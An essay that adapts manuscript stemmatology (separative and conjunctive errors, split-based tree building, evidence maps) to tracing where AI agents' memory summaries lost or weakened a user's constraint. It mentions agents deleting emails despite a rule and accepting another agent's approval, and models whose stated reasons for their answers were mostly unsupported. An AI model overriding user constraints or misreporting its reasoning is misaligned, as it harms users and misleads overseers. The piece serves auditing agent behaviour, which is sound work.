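The editor first collects the surviving witnesses and collates them, lining up their texts and marking every variation unit, then decides which reading in each unit is the error. An error here is any departure from the original, even a deliberate improvement, so a true statement can be an error. In Aidan Conti's example from the handbook, the *Golden Legend*, a medieval collection of saints' lives, dates the Arab invasion of Sicily to 331, five centuries too early. The author seems to have taken the date from a source, so copies with 331 preserve the original and copies with 831 contain a later change. Similarly, a summariser that silently corrects a user's wrong date introduces an error.

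Chiesa shows the next steps with the *Apocolocyntosis*, Seneca's satire on the dead emperor Claudius. It survives in three main manuscripts, S, V and L, from the ninth to the twelfth century. These are some of their errors:

| Original | Error | Found in |
|---|---|---|
| *erat resonante* ("was … rattling") | *fratrae sonante* (nonsense) | S |
| *ac talibus* ("and such") | *actibus* ("deeds", senseless here) | V and L |
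| *mimum* ("mime") | *nimium* ("too much") | V and L |
| *Fabam* ("bean") | *famam* or *fama* ("fame") | S, V and L |

V and L probably don't descend from S, even though S is the oldest of the three. They have the correct words where S has nonsense, and a scribe copying from S could hardly have guessed them. Maas called an error like this in S a *separative error*. He defined it, as quoted in the University of Antwerp's *error (separative)*, as an error in one witness that nobody could have removed by conjecture before the other witness was written.

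V and L share *actibus*, which is a *conjunctive error*. By Maas's test, given in the University of Antwerp's *error (conjunctive)*, two scribes are highly unlikely to have made such an error independently. V and L must therefore share an ancestor that S does not descend from. *Nimium* fails the test because both scribes faced a rare word that looks like a very common one, and each could have made the same slip. Scholars have called this polygenesis since the 1930s.

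It can be hard to tell whether scribes inherited a shared error or made it independently. The University of Helsinki's *Error, conjunctive* gives an example from a commentary by Thomas Aquinas on a work about the names of God. One manuscript has *omnia* ("all") and two have *divina* ("divine"), which the entry treats as a sign that those two are related. But "divine" must occur often in such a commentary, so two scribes could each have written it out of habit. Another Helsinki entry, *Error, indicative or significant*, acknowledges that assessing readings is difficult in practice.

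Separative errors have a different weakness, because a clever scribe may correct them. The University of Helsinki's *Error, separative* discusses a passage from Seneca's letters where one manuscript describes a man who "followed" (*secutus*) the duties of a good citizen, and another has "carried out" (*executus*). The entry concludes that the second manuscript does not descend from the first, unless its scribe corrected the error. That is a real possibility, since the correction takes only two letters.

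The editor can then discard copies of surviving copies, which add no evidence unless the manuscript they were copied from has since lost a page. By Maas's rule, a manuscript that descends from another must contain all of the other's significant errors and at least one more. Trovato describes this as a necessary condition. It isn't quite sufficient, because the same pattern would appear if both manuscripts were copied from a lost one and the better scribe made no errors. S, V and L each have errors of their own, so the editor keeps all three.

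Finally, if all the witnesses share an error that the author could not have made, they descend from a faulty archetype. Chiesa's evidence is *famam*, which replaced a reference to a worthless kind of stage show that medieval scribes wouldn't have known. This is less convincing than *actibus*, because more than one scribe could have changed the same letter to turn a rare expression into a common word. All the manuscripts also seem to lack a large piece of the story between chapters 7 and 8, which is better evidence because separate scribes are unlikely to have lost the same passage by chance.

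### Why correct readings don't count

S and V agree in most of their words, but this doesn't show that they are closely related, because accurate scribes would have written the same words whichever manuscript they copied from. Parker found a rate of ten changes per thousand words, which gives a scribe a 99% chance of keeping any given word. Agreement in a correct word is therefore almost as likely between distantly related manuscripts as between closely related ones.

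The rule assumes that copyists get most things right, which is not always true of summarisers. In ConPACT's tool-use setting, gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt kept only 18.5% of constraints. Two independent summaries would seldom both keep the same constraint, so finding it in both is some evidence that one comes from the other. The evidence favours a connection by at most about five to one (1 ÷ 0.185), and by less if the user repeated or stressed the constraint, since both summaries might then have kept it independently.

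### Four summaries of one rule

Suppose a user gives an agent a rule about deleting emails, and four summaries of the conversation survive. Nobody recorded which summaries were derived from which others.

```
Original: Never delete emails from clients without my written approval until 30 June.

A: Avoid deleting client emails without approval until 30 June.
B: Avoid deleting client emails without approval.
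C: Never delete emails without written sign-off.
D: Never delete emails without written sign-off until 30 June.
```

There are five variation units. The last column gives an invented but plausible chance that a summariser with no connection to the others would make the same change:

| Original | Change | Found in | Chance of arising again |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | avoid | A and B | 20% |
| written | left out | A and B | 40% |
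| from clients | left out | C and D | 30% |
| approval | sign-off | C and D | 2% |
| until 30 June | left out | B and C | 50% |

Four of the units separate A and B from C and D, but the date groups B with C. The two groupings can't both reflect the same family tree, so unless a summariser drew on more than one source, at least one change must have happened twice.

The date is the detail that two summarisers are most likely to drop independently, because it makes no difference to what the agent should do next and the sentence reads well without it. They are unlikely to both replace "approval" with "sign-off" independently, because they could also choose "permission", "consent", "authorisation" or "go-ahead".

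The difference can be put in numbers. If C inherited a change from the same source as B, it will almost certainly contain that change. If the two are unrelated, C will contain it with probability *p*, the chance in the last column. A shared change therefore favours common descent by roughly

1 / *p*

to one. For the date this is only 2 to 1, but for "sign-off" it is 50 to 1. Conti quotes Spencer, Mooney and colleagues, who made the same point about manuscripts in 2004. They wrote that a variant which arose many times reveals little about descent, while a very improbable one is strong evidence.

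Grouping A with B and C with D requires one coincidence, the double loss of the date, which has a 50% chance. Grouping B with C instead requires the other four changes to have happened twice, with a combined chance of 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.02, or about 1 in 2,000. The first tree is therefore about a thousand times more likely. Leaving out the "sign-off" change reduces the advantage to about 21 to 1. That ratio is probably still too high, because the calculation treats the changes as independent, and a summariser with little space may drop several qualifiers at once.

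This is the simplest tree that fits:

```
Original
├─ A: Avoid deleting client emails without approval until 30 June.
│  └─ B: loses the date
└─ D: Never delete emails without written sign-off until 30 June.
   └─ C: loses the date
```

The French medievalist Joseph Bédier objected that editors' trees have two main branches suspiciously often. Four summaries are few enough to check by hand, but larger families need an algorithm.

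The missing date is a good separative error, although it can't connect B with C. A can't descend from B, because a summariser reading B had no way to recover "30 June", and D can't descend from C for the same reason. Neither pair descends from the other, because only C and D still have "written" and only A and B still mention clients.

B contains all of A's changes plus one more, so by Maas's criterion it could be a copy of A. It could also come from a lost summary that A reproduced exactly. In either case, B adds nothing to A's evidence about the rule, and C adds nothing to D's.

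All four summaries also omit "my", so none of them specifies whose approval counts. This is weak evidence that they descend from a single lost summary that had already left the word out, because different summarisers could easily have dropped it independently. As with the cattle in the steward's letter, a reader without the original wouldn't notice the omission.

Without the original, an investigator could group A with B and C with D, but might get the direction of a change wrong. "Sign-off" is the rarer term, so the harder-reading rule would suggest it came first.

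### Omissions that summarisers share

Real loss rates show how little a shared omission may prove. The last column applies the same formula to results from Wang and colleagues and Salle and colleagues:

| What two summaries both lack | Loss rate | Odds favouring common descent |
|---|---|---|
| A constraint in ConPACT, average over all methods | 83% | 1.2 to 1 |
| A scope exclusion in SWE-chat | 36.8% | 2.7 to 1 |
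| A process instruction in SWE-chat | 35.9% | 2.8 to 1 |
| A feature requirement in SWE-chat | 6.2% | 16 to 1 |
| A constraint in ConPACT's research setting, GPT-5.4-mini with Pi's prompt | 2% | 50 to 1 |

An omission is good evidence only if the summariser rarely omits that kind of thing. These odds are probably still too high, because they use average loss rates. A constraint that one summary has lost is more likely than average to be easy to lose, so another summariser is more likely to lose it too.

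Using a different summariser doesn't remove the problem. On average, every method in ConPACT lost process constraints most often. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared two methods that work in very different ways, with these results when each cut the text to half its length:

| Method | Constraints kept | Procedures kept |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, which writes a new summary | 53% | 83% |
| LLMLingua-2, which deletes words | 21% | 72% |

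Both lost constraints more often than procedures. Two summaries with the same missing prohibition could therefore come from unrelated runs of unrelated tools.

Lost attributions are equally poor evidence of a common ancestor. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) groups authority collapse with compaction as forms of lossy rewriting, and Zhan and colleagues found authority collapse in almost every combination they tested. If two memories present a tool's claim as plain fact, each model may have dropped the source independently.

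*MemFail* (2026), a set of tests for memory systems, includes a task for detecting the loss of a condition, such as the date in the example. Each text contains, among four to seven unrelated facts, a rule that something behaves a certain way only under a certain condition. The system then has to predict the behaviour in a particular situation. If its memory has kept the rule but lost the condition, it will predict the behaviour even where the condition isn't met. A harder version spreads the rule over three sentences. Running several summarisers on the same texts would show how often they lose the same condition independently, which is the *p* in the formula.

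Odd wording needs checking too, because a model may use some expressions often. If one summariser writes "sign-off" in half of its summaries, finding the word in two of them is weak evidence that they are related. Headings and phrases from a shared prompt are no evidence, since every summary written with that prompt will contain them.

If the original history still exists, an investigator can run the same summariser on it a hundred times and count how often each change appears. An editor of manuscripts can't repeat the copying this way because the scribe is dead. If the history is gone, running the summariser on similar histories with similar constraints would give a rougher estimate.

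### Texts that share few words

A more basic objection is that paraphrase leaves too little to compare. Two manuscripts of the same work usually match word for word over long stretches, so a difference stands out. Two summaries may have hardly a phrase in common, so comparing their words will show differences everywhere. Constraints are also very short. Trovato lists sonnets among texts that may be too short for the method, and a constraint may be shorter than two lines of a sonnet.

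One can compare the parts of a constraint (its force, action, object, exception, approver and duration) instead of its words. "Hold off on removing anything a client sent unless you have the OK" shares almost no words with A, but it has the same force, action and object, and lacks A's date.

Philologists already make comparisons of this kind. According to Marina Buzzoni, the Old Norwegian prose translation of the *Song of Roland* has a place in the stemma of the French poem, and editors can use it to choose between French readings. Although the translator changed the language and turned the verse into prose, the content still shows which French version the translator worked from. Kapitan (2025), in *A digital perspective on the role of a stemma*, discusses a school of German scholars who use stemmas to study how later writers expanded or shortened a work, or turned prose into verse. She treats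 the tree as a starting point for asking why a text changed, which is also a sensible way to use a tree of summaries.

Models can probably do much of the comparing. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 and a second model judge whether 1,985 shortened texts still contained a constraint. The two models agreed in 98.5% of cases, although both were allowed to accept a paraphrase. These were yes-or-no judgments about whole constraints. Judging six parts separately is harder and would need its own check against human readers.

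However, comparing only the meaning would treat "approval" and "sign-off" as one reading and discard the best evidence in the example. That would reduce the odds from a thousand to one to about 21 to one. The remaining differences are also the kind that arise repeatedly in unrelated summaries, because each part can only be present or missing. It would be better to use the parts to find which phrases correspond, then compare the wording within each pair.

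Unusual wording may not last, since the next summariser could turn "sign-off" back into "approval". A wrong detail would be more durable. If two summaries both had "until 30 July", the two summarisers would be unlikely to have made that mistake independently, so the error would be conjunctive. It would also be separative, because a later summariser without the original would have no reason to correct it. The judge that Salle and colleagues used already labels a constraint "contradicted" when the summary conflicts with it and "dropped" when it is absent. Shared contradictions are a more promising place to look for evidence of descent than shared omissions.

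Wrong details elsewhere in the summaries can also connect them. If A and B both reported 640 emails in an inbox that held 460, the shared mistake would link them even if their versions of the rule had nothing distinctive in common. As long as the rule and the number reached the summary by the same route, such details help when a single constraint is too short to provide enough evidence.

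## Computing the tree and testing its branches

The number of possible trees grows very quickly with the number of witnesses. Hoenen (2022), in *Can the Language of the Collation Be Translated into the Language of the Stemma?*, puts the number at more than 100 billion for ten manuscripts. Jurczak (2026), in *Testing stemmata against the evidence*, presents a computer method that stays close to an editor's reasoning. It finds the tree with the most support from shared readings and can also measure the evidence for each branch of a tree someone else has drawn.

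### Turning readings into splits

The method starts from a collation, a table with a row for each variation unit and a column for each witness. In each row, the witnesses that share a reading stand on one side and the rest on the other. This division is a *split*. The four summaries of the rule about client emails produce only two different splits:

| Variation unit | Split |
|---|---|
| "never" or "avoid" | AB against CD |
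| "written" kept or lost | AB against CD |
| clients mentioned or not | AB against CD |
| "approval" or "sign-off" | AB against CD |
| date kept or lost | AD against BC |

The weight of a split is the number of units that produce it, so AB against CD has a weight of 4 and AD against BC has a weight of 1. A unit with three or more readings produces one split for each reading.

A split places a change between the two pairs of witnesses, and it is the same whether "sign-off" replaced "approval" or the reverse. An investigator can therefore group the witnesses first and decide later which readings are errors, whereas Lachmann's method requires that decision at the start. Henri Quentin, a Benedictine monk editing the Latin Bible, proposed this order of work in 1926.

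Every branch of a tree is also a split, because cutting the branch separates the witnesses into two sides. Two splits fit on the same tree only if they are *compatible*. To test this, one compares each side of the first split with each side of the second, and at least one of the four intersections must be empty. The two splits here fail:

- AB and AD have A in common.
- AB and BC have B in common.
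- CD and AD have D in common.
- CD and BC have C in common.

The splits therefore cross, so no tree can contain both. If only B had lost the date, the second split would have been B against ACD, which is compatible with the first because B and CD share no witness.

### Choosing the heaviest tree

The mathematician Peter Buneman proved in 1971 that a set of splits fits a tree exactly when no two of them cross, and that there is only one such tree. To find the best-supported tree, one can therefore look for the heaviest set of splits without a crossing pair. Jurczak's method solves this problem:

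maximise Σ w(σ) · y(σ)

subject to y(σ) + y(τ) ≤ 1 for every crossing pair σ and τ

Here w(σ) is the weight of the split σ, and y(σ) is 1 if the tree keeps that split and 0 if it doesn't. The condition prevents the tree from keeping two splits that cross. For the four summaries, the crossing splits have weights of 4 and 1, so the method keeps the heavier one, AB against CD. This is the same grouping as before, in which the lost date is a coincidence.

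The method is exact because the program proves that no other set of splits is heavier. Many tree-building programs test only promising trees and can miss the best one. An exact search can become very slow as the number of witnesses grows, but Jurczak solved a case with 54 manuscripts and 1,425 candidate splits in seconds.

A proof that a tree is the heaviest is only as useful as the weights. Jurczak counts every unit equally, which works poorly for summaries. Five details that summarisers often lose would outweigh a shared "sign-off", although "sign-off" is much better evidence. An investigator could instead weight each change by log₁₀(1/*p*), where *p* is the chance that an unrelated summariser would make the same change. "Sign-off", at 2%, would then count for 1.7 and the lost date, at 50%, for 0.3. The total for AB against CD would be 3.3, which is 3 more than for AD against BC. A lead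 of 3 means odds of 10³, the thousand to one calculated earlier.

The method also treats the units as independent. Suppose two summaries omit the whole constraint. A table with a row for each of its six parts would count that one omission six times. A better table would add one row for the constraint as a whole and mark its parts as unreadable wherever the constraint is absent.

Jurczak's method can handle such gaps, as it must for damaged manuscripts. But comparing incomplete splits in pairs is not enough, because with five or more witnesses, three such splits can be compatible in pairs and still not fit on one tree. The program therefore checks whether the whole set fits on one tree, and searches again if it doesn't.

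### Finding where the tree begins

The result for the four summaries looks like this:

```
A         C
 \       /
  •-----•
 /       \
B         D
```

This tree has no root, which would mark where the text entered it. The root could be on the middle line or any of the four outer lines, and each position implies a different history. Shared readings alone can't determine the position, because a split doesn't show which side's reading came first.

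To place the root, the investigator chooses a reference text and counts only departures from it. With the user's original instruction as the reference, A and B share two departures ("avoid" and the loss of "written"), and C and D share two others ("sign-off" and the loss of the clients). Each pair therefore forms its own branch from the original.

The result changes if the investigator has lost the original and wrongly assumes that D preserves it. A and B then share four departures from the reference, while C and D share none and no longer form a family. The mention of clients in A and B looks like a summariser's addition.

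Editors face this problem with Thegan's ninth-century life of the emperor Louis the Pious. Two passages appear in only three of the manuscripts. Ernst Tremp, who edited the text in 1995, judged them authentic. If he is right, the other manuscripts descend from a copy that left them out. If someone added the passages later, the three manuscripts that contain them descend from the copy with the additions. Jurczak found that the unrooted tree is the same in both cases, so its direction depends on Tremp's judgement. Anyone who still has the user's original message can determine the tree's direction without such a judgement.

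### Other ways to build a tree

*Neighbour joining* uses only the distances between witnesses. A and B differ in one unit, while A and C differ in all five. The program repeatedly joins two witnesses that are close to each other, after allowing for how far each is from the rest. The method is fast, but it reduces the evidence about each pair to a single number, so the tree doesn't show which readings support a branch.

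*Parsimony* selects the tree that needs the fewest changes. If A is paired with B and C with D, the five units need six changes, because the date has to change twice. Pairing A with D and B with C needs nine. Parsimony can also use imperfect evidence. If nine out of ten related copies share an error and the tenth has corrected it, parsimony still counts the error as evidence for grouping all ten and treats the correction as one later change, whereas Jurczak's method does not count the error as evidence for that group.

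*Bayesian inference* uses a model of how texts change to estimate how probable each tree is, given the readings. It can show several plausible trees, but the probabilities depend on the model.

*A Compression-Based Method for Stemmatic Analysis* (Roos, Heikkilä and Myllymäki, 2006) describes RHM, a program made for texts. RHM measures the similarity of short passages by how well they compress together. Passages with long matching strings of letters count as similar, so reversing the order of two words matters less than replacing them. The method is probably less useful for summaries, which may share a meaning but few strings.

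The program Semstem guesses the wording of the lost copies, finds the most likely tree for those guesses, then uses the tree to improve them. According to the University of Helsinki's *Semstem*, the program allows more than two branches at any point and can make one surviving copy the ancestor of another. That would help with agents, whose snapshots often descend directly from one another. Jurczak's method puts every surviving copy at the tip of a branch, so it would show copies A and B side by side even if B came from A.

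### A text with a known history

It's hard to tell which of these methods works best on real manuscripts, because nobody knows the true tree. Researchers therefore made an artificial tradition known as Heinrichi. Seventeen volunteers hand-copied an old Finnish text about the death of Bishop Henry, often from one another's copies, and the organisers recorded who copied what. They also withheld some copies to imitate the loss of manuscripts, according to the page where the University of Helsinki published the data. Jurczak used 37 copies with 1,208 variation units.

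The score compares three copies at a time. In each tree, a program checks whether the first or the second copy is closer to the third. A proposed tree gets a point if it agrees with the true one, and half a point if only one of the two trees has a tie. These are the results in percent:

| Method | Score on Heinrichi |
|---|---|
| Neighbour joining | 67.9 |
| RHM | 77.8–83.1 |
| Jurczak's exact method | 79.1–82.3 |
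| Semstem | 81.1–83.9 |
| Parsimony | 81.7 |
| Bayesian inference | 82.2 |

These scores look better than they are because a proposal with no connections at all would score slightly above 50%. A score of 82% is only about 60% of the way from that baseline to a perfect score.

Apart from neighbour joining, the methods do about equally well, and one artificial tradition can't show which is best. RHM also had an advantage because it used the actual words, while the others used only coded variants. The exact method's range comes from twelve trees that tie for the greatest weight. They are equally well supported but not equally accurate, so exactness doesn't bring the result closer to the truth. Jurczak acknowledges this and argues that the method is more valuable for checking a stemma, because every branch comes with a list of the readings that support it.

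### Measuring the evidence for a branch

Jurczak calls this check an *evidence map*. It gives three numbers for each family in a stemma:

- **Support** is the number of units where all members of the family share a reading that no other witness has.
- **Crossing weight** is the total support of the rival families that cross it.
- **Stability** shows how much the family depends on particular units. The program draws units at random from the collation, with repeats allowed, until it has a new collation of the same size. It does this 200 times, finds the heaviest tree each time, and reports how often the family appears.

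For AB against CD in the four summaries, the support is 4 and the crossing weight is 1. The stability is 94%, which is the chance that a random draw of five units includes the date no more than twice. That is high, but Jurczak calls a family solid only if it also has a support of at least 15. A constraint with six parts is unlikely to provide that much support, so an investigator would need evidence from the rest of the summary.

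Jurczak tested the map on the life of Saint Donatus of Arezzo, which Pierluigi Licciardello edited in 2018 from 54 manuscripts. Licciardello's stemma has twelve named families. Five of them show how much the evidence varies:

| Family | Manuscripts | Support | Crossing weight | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ | 2 | 188 | 89 | 100% |
| μ | 13 | 8 | 502 | 91% |
| π | 2 | 14 | 149 | 54% |
| υ | 4 | 3 | 176 | 18% |
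| ν | 29 | 0 | 805 | under 10% |

The family at the top of the stemma, ν, has 29 manuscripts and no supporting reading. This doesn't prove Licciardello wrong. A shared reading stops counting as support as soon as one scribe changes it, so large families tend to have low support. Licciardello may also have relied on partial agreements or on evidence other than readings. The crossing weight overstates the evidence against ν, because the rival families can also conflict with one another. A tree that includes all twelve of Licciardello's families weighs 569, only 3% less than the heaviest tree, which weighs 587. Most of that difference is due to ν, so the readings offer no evidence for the family and only modest evidence against it.

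The map is more helpful for υ, because it traces the problem to one manuscript, L5. Without L5, the other three members form a family in 99% of the random collations, so an editor can concentrate on where L5 belongs. Licciardello had noted at six places that L5 departs from the rest of υ.

This test was partly circular because the edition often lists manuscripts by family instead of one by one, so Licciardello's grouping was already in the data. When Jurczak replaced each family label with its members, the exact method recovered eight to ten of the twelve families. Without that replacement, no method recovered more than two.

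The *Getica*, a sixth-century history of the Goths, provides a more independent test. Theodor Mommsen edited it in 1882 and sorted the manuscripts into three groups, two of which he derived from a common ancestor. Jurczak found 2 units supporting that ancestor and 167 linking one of the two groups with the third. The map also placed one manuscript differently from Mommsen's stemma. Jurczak then read a later edition by Grillone, which had changed the stemma at the same two points. This is only one edition, but it suggests that the map can find places where a stemma should be rechecked.

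*Predicate Logic as a Modeling Language* (Bruynooghe, Blockeel and colleagues, 2014) describes a stricter way to check a proposed stemma. Its program tries to fill in the unknown readings so that each reading has only one source. The tree of the four summaries would fail this test because B and C lost the date separately, but the failure would at least identify the date as the detail that needs explaining. Unlike Jurczak's method, the program can also represent a summary made from two earlier ones, because it allows a copy to have more than one parent.

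### Language models as tree-builders

When Hoenen wrote in 2022, no deep-learning method for building stemmata was known. Hoenen trained a small network to place one missing manuscript on an otherwise known tree, and it found the exact position for 9 of 12 manuscripts. Current language models can attempt to build the whole tree.

Jurczak gave fifteen models the same tables of readings that the exact method used, with anonymous labels in place of the manuscripts' names. Claude Fable 5.2 scored best, averaging 83.3 on Heinrichi over three runs. Three further runs lowered its average to 82.5, still level with the best exact trees. GPT-6.1 Sol came next at 72.0, and the lowest score was 52.0, about what a proposal with no connections would get. Four models, including Gemini 4 Argon, produced no usable tree for Heinrichi.

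Fable's result could partly reflect memorisation, because the University of Helsinki published the true tree with the data. The anonymous labels make the text harder to recognise, but a model could still recognise the pattern of readings. Jurczak didn't run a control with a new or reshuffled tradition. Fable also recovered 8 or 9 of the 12 Donatus families, and that answer is less likely to have appeared in the same form in its training data.

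The models' explanations were much less reliable than Fable's trees. Eight models cited readings for their families that a program could check against the table, making 306 claims in all. A claim met the definition of support if every manuscript named had the reading and no other manuscript did. Only 41% of the claims passed. The table shows five of the eight models:

| Model | Heinrichi score | Claims | True of every manuscript named | Also met the definition of support |
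|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3 | 34 | 25 | 5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 72.0 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 68.0 | 95 | 58 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 62.8 | 68 | 27 | 15 |
| Grok 4.7 | 57.7 | 31 | 28 | 28 |
| All eight | – | 306 | 192 | 125 |

Fable built the best trees but gave mostly poor reasons for them. Most of its claims were true, but the readings it cited usually also occurred outside the family, so they were weak evidence that the family existed. Grok's evidence was the most reliable, yet its trees were among the weakest. A model's stated reasons are therefore a poor guide to whether its tree is right, and perhaps also to how it built the tree.

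This matters less if someone checks the tree separately. An investigator can calculate support and crossing weight for any tree, whoever proposed it. They could ask a model how a set of summaries is related, ignore its explanation, and count the readings for and against each branch.

### Bédier's objection

Joseph Bédier's doubts about stemmata began with a short Old French poem, the *Lai de l'Ombre*. He first edited it in 1890, using a stemma with two main branches. *The silva portentosa of stemmatology* (Haugen, 2016) recounts that by his second edition, in 1913, he had noticed that nearly every stemma of an Old French text had two main branches, which he called a strange law. In 1928 he counted 105 such stemmata out of 110.

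Bédier doubted that so many texts had been transmitted in two branches, and suspected the editors. If a stemma has three independent branches, a reading found in two of them is probably original, and the editor should normally print it. If it has only two, there is often no majority reading and the editor can choose. The University of Helsinki's *Bédier, Joseph* explains that Bédier thought most philologists wanted this freedom. He abandoned Lachmann's method and recommended staying close to a single good manuscript.

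Others have replied that the loss of manuscripts could produce the same pattern. An archetype must have at least two surviving branches, because otherwise the latest common ancestor would be further down the tree. If most manuscripts perish, a third branch from the same copy will often disappear. Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2026), in *On the transmission of texts*, simulated this process for French tales of chivalry. In their model, each manuscript has a chance of being copied and a chance of being lost in any period. Only 1.4% to 4.4% of the simulated manuscripts survived.

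In an earlier version of the study, Camps and colleagues (2025) found two main branches in 60% to 64% of the simulated stemmata, compared with 77% of 117 real ones. Their conclusion that they had solved Bédier's paradox goes slightly too far, since their margin of error for the real stemmata runs from 65% to 86%, just above the simulated range. Real stemmata are also more lopsided than the simulated ones. Loss probably explains most, but not all, of the two-branched trees.

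Jurczak counted an even higher share in two series of the *Monumenta Germaniae Historica*, a large German collection of late antique and medieval texts. Of the 94 stemmata with a clear top division, 90 (96%) had two branches, about the same share as in Bédier's count. However, three editors drew 70 of the 94, and their habits may have affected the total.

Jurczak then tested whether the readings that editors had printed supported their top divisions. Fourteen texts had enough evidence. A division counted as supported if each branch with more than one manuscript was a stable family, and as contradicted if a stable family crossed one of the branches. Four divisions were supported, four contradicted, and six undecided. All four supported divisions set a single manuscript against the rest, so only one branch had to pass the test.

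The editors' divisions were much better supported than random divisions of the same manuscripts, but only because the editors had identified the smaller families correctly. They were no better supported than random divisions that also kept every stable family together. Bédier therefore seems to have been partly right. The top of the tree often depends on the editor's judgement, although the lower branches usually rest on good evidence. However, fourteen texts are a small sample, and the editors may have had evidence that Jurczak couldn't count, since editors don't print every reading.

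The poem Bédier edited shows that the number of main branches can depend entirely on where the tree is rooted. Bédier divided its seven manuscripts into groups of four and three, while Quentin found three branches. Jurczak's calculation showed that both groupings fit the same unrooted tree, apart from one manuscript that Quentin derived from two sources. The printed readings clearly determine the shape of that tree, but whether it has two main branches or three depends on which readings one considers original.

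The method of building the tree can also create branches that never existed. Suppose three scribes copy the same manuscript independently, and two happen to make the same mistake. Those two copies then look like a family. If no other grouping conflicts with this one, Jurczak's method keeps it, because every extra split adds weight, and the three branches become two. Moors and McCollum (2025), in *From a Computer-Assisted Stemma to a Phylogenetic Tree*, may have found a case of this in a medieval Dutch poem. A stemma from 1918 has three main branches, but a program based on shared errors produced two from the readings that the editors had considered important. Nobody knows the true tree, though Moors and McCollum's separate Bayesian analysis largely agreed with the 1918 stemma.

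Summaries are especially prone to false families, because different summarisers often lose the same details. Suppose three summarisers work independently from the same history, which contains ten details that each of them has a 50% chance of losing. For any one detail, the chance that exactly two of the three lose it is 3/8. The chance of at least one such coincidence among the ten is

1 − (5/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.99, or 99%.

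Jurczak suggests accepting a family only if its support is higher than chance would produce. If a pair had to share at least five losses, the risk of a false pair in this example would fall to about 1%. But that threshold would also reject both real pairs among the four summaries, because the summaries in each pair share only two departures from the original.

Weighting the changes by rarity would solve part of this problem. Five losses with a 50% chance each add up to 1.5 on the logarithmic scale. C and D would pass because they reach 2.2 with only two changes, one of which is "sign-off". A and B reach only 1.1, so an investigator would need to find something else they share, such as the same wrong number elsewhere in the summary.

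## Finding the step at which a constraint was weakened

An editor has to infer from shared errors which manuscript came from which. An agent's software creates each memory, so it can record what went into it. If it does, the family tree of memories is already known, and the remaining task is to find the branch on which the constraint changed.

However, the records are often poor. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* proposes that software log, for each compaction, which pieces of text went in and came out, which constraints survived, and where to find the full transcript. Current logs leave much of this out. In one set that the paper discusses, the logs rarely included user approvals and never included timestamps. In another, from multi-agent systems, the best of three early methods identified the step responsible for a failure in only 14.2% of cases. If snapshots were saved, following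 one known constraint through them should be easier, because those methods had to find any kind of mistake in an ordinary log.

### Scoring the parts of a constraint

The investigator first splits the original constraint into its six parts: force, action, object, exception, approver and duration. The investigator then compares each snapshot with the original and scores every part as kept, weaker, stricter or missing. A part changed at the first compaction where its score is not "kept".

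Here are four constructed snapshots of the rule "For the rest of this session, never delete any email except spam unless I confirm":

```
S1: For the rest of this session, never delete any email
    except spam unless the user confirms.
S2: For the rest of this session, never delete any email
    except spam without confirmation.
S3: For the rest of this session, avoid deleting any email
    except spam without confirmation.
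S4: For the rest of this session, avoid deleting any email
    except spam and promotions without confirmation.
```

| Snapshot | Force | Action | Object | Exception | Approver | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| S2 | kept | kept | kept | kept | missing | kept |
| S3 | weaker | kept | kept | kept | missing | kept |
| S4 | weaker | kept | kept | weaker | missing | kept |

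A judge that answers only yes or no would probably find the constraint in all four versions. The table shows three separate changes, so the rule wasn't weakened at a single step. Which change matters depends on what the agent did. If it deleted forty promotional emails without asking, the likely cause is the fourth compaction, because the exception in S3 didn't cover them. If it accepted another agent's approval, the likely cause is the second compaction.

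A reader should compare each snapshot with the original, not only with the one before it. "Never" can become "avoid" and then "try not to", and a reader who compares only consecutive snapshots might accept each change as a fair paraphrase.

Hiding a snapshot's place in the sequence from the reader also helps, because a reader who expects a lost part to stay lost will tend to judge it missing. Salle and colleagues gave their judge model one summary at a time, with no other information about the run. The judge had to search the whole text for each of the three rules and count a rule as dropped unless the summary explicitly stated it.

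Zerhoudi and colleagues already split rules in a simple way. Their program reduces each rule to a negation and an object phrase, then checks that both appear in the compacted text. It would probably flag S3, which is missing "never", but pass S2, because the program doesn't check for the approver.

Finding where a part changed doesn't prove that the change caused the agent's action. To test that, the investigator can put the part back into the snapshot and rerun the agent several times. When Chen restored a whole rule this way, the violations stopped.

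### Twenty-eight compactions in a line

Suppose an agent has compacted its memory 28 times, about the average for GPT-5.3-Codex at the lowest threshold that Salle and colleagues tested. The original history contained the constraint and the last snapshot lacks it. If a lost constraint never comes back, the investigator can find the loss by repeatedly checking the middle of the range that remains. Here is the search when the 19th compaction caused the loss:

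| Snapshot checked | Constraint | Compactions still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | present | 15–28 |
| 21 | missing | 15–21 |
| 17 | present | 18–21 |
| 19 | missing | 18–19 |
| 18 | present | 19 |

Five checks are always enough, because five yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to 2⁵ = 32 possibilities. In general, *n* compactions need log₂ *n* checks, rounded up. Programmers use the same search to find which change broke a program.

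The investigator needs a sixth check if nobody has yet read the last snapshot. A violation isn't enough to show that the constraint was gone, because in the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, the agent occasionally deleted emails even when the summary still contained the constraint.

Different parts may have changed at different steps, so each part needs its own search. Six searches could take up to 30 scores, compared with 168 for scoring every part in every snapshot. The searches reduce reading by a smaller proportion, because a person who opens snapshot 14 can score all six parts at once.

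Halving is mainly useful when a person does the reading or the snapshots are very long. A model can score all 28 summaries with little compute. A full set of scores can also reveal a constraint that disappeared and returned, which halving can miss.

Whether a loss is permanent depends on how the memory works. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) compared two designs in which an agent read a long document containing twelve facts and compacted its memory along the way. One design overwrote the memory with a summary each time and lost roughly half the facts, however often it compacted. The other kept the whole document in an archive, fetched the relevant parts when asked a question, and recalled about 95% of the facts. A fact lost through overwriting can be recovered only from outside the memory, while a fact missing from one snapshot of an archive-based memory can easily appear in a later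 one.

### When one memory feeds several others

An agent can also pass its memory to several helpers. Suppose memory A feeds B and C, B's agent writes reports D and E, and C's agent writes F and G:

```
Original instruction
└─ A
   ├─ B
   │  ├─ D
   │  └─ E
   └─ C
      ├─ F
      └─ G
```

If the text of A, B and C was saved, the investigator can find the step by reading them. But if that text is gone or encrypted, and the log records only which memory came from which, the evidence is whether each of the four reports contains the constraint.

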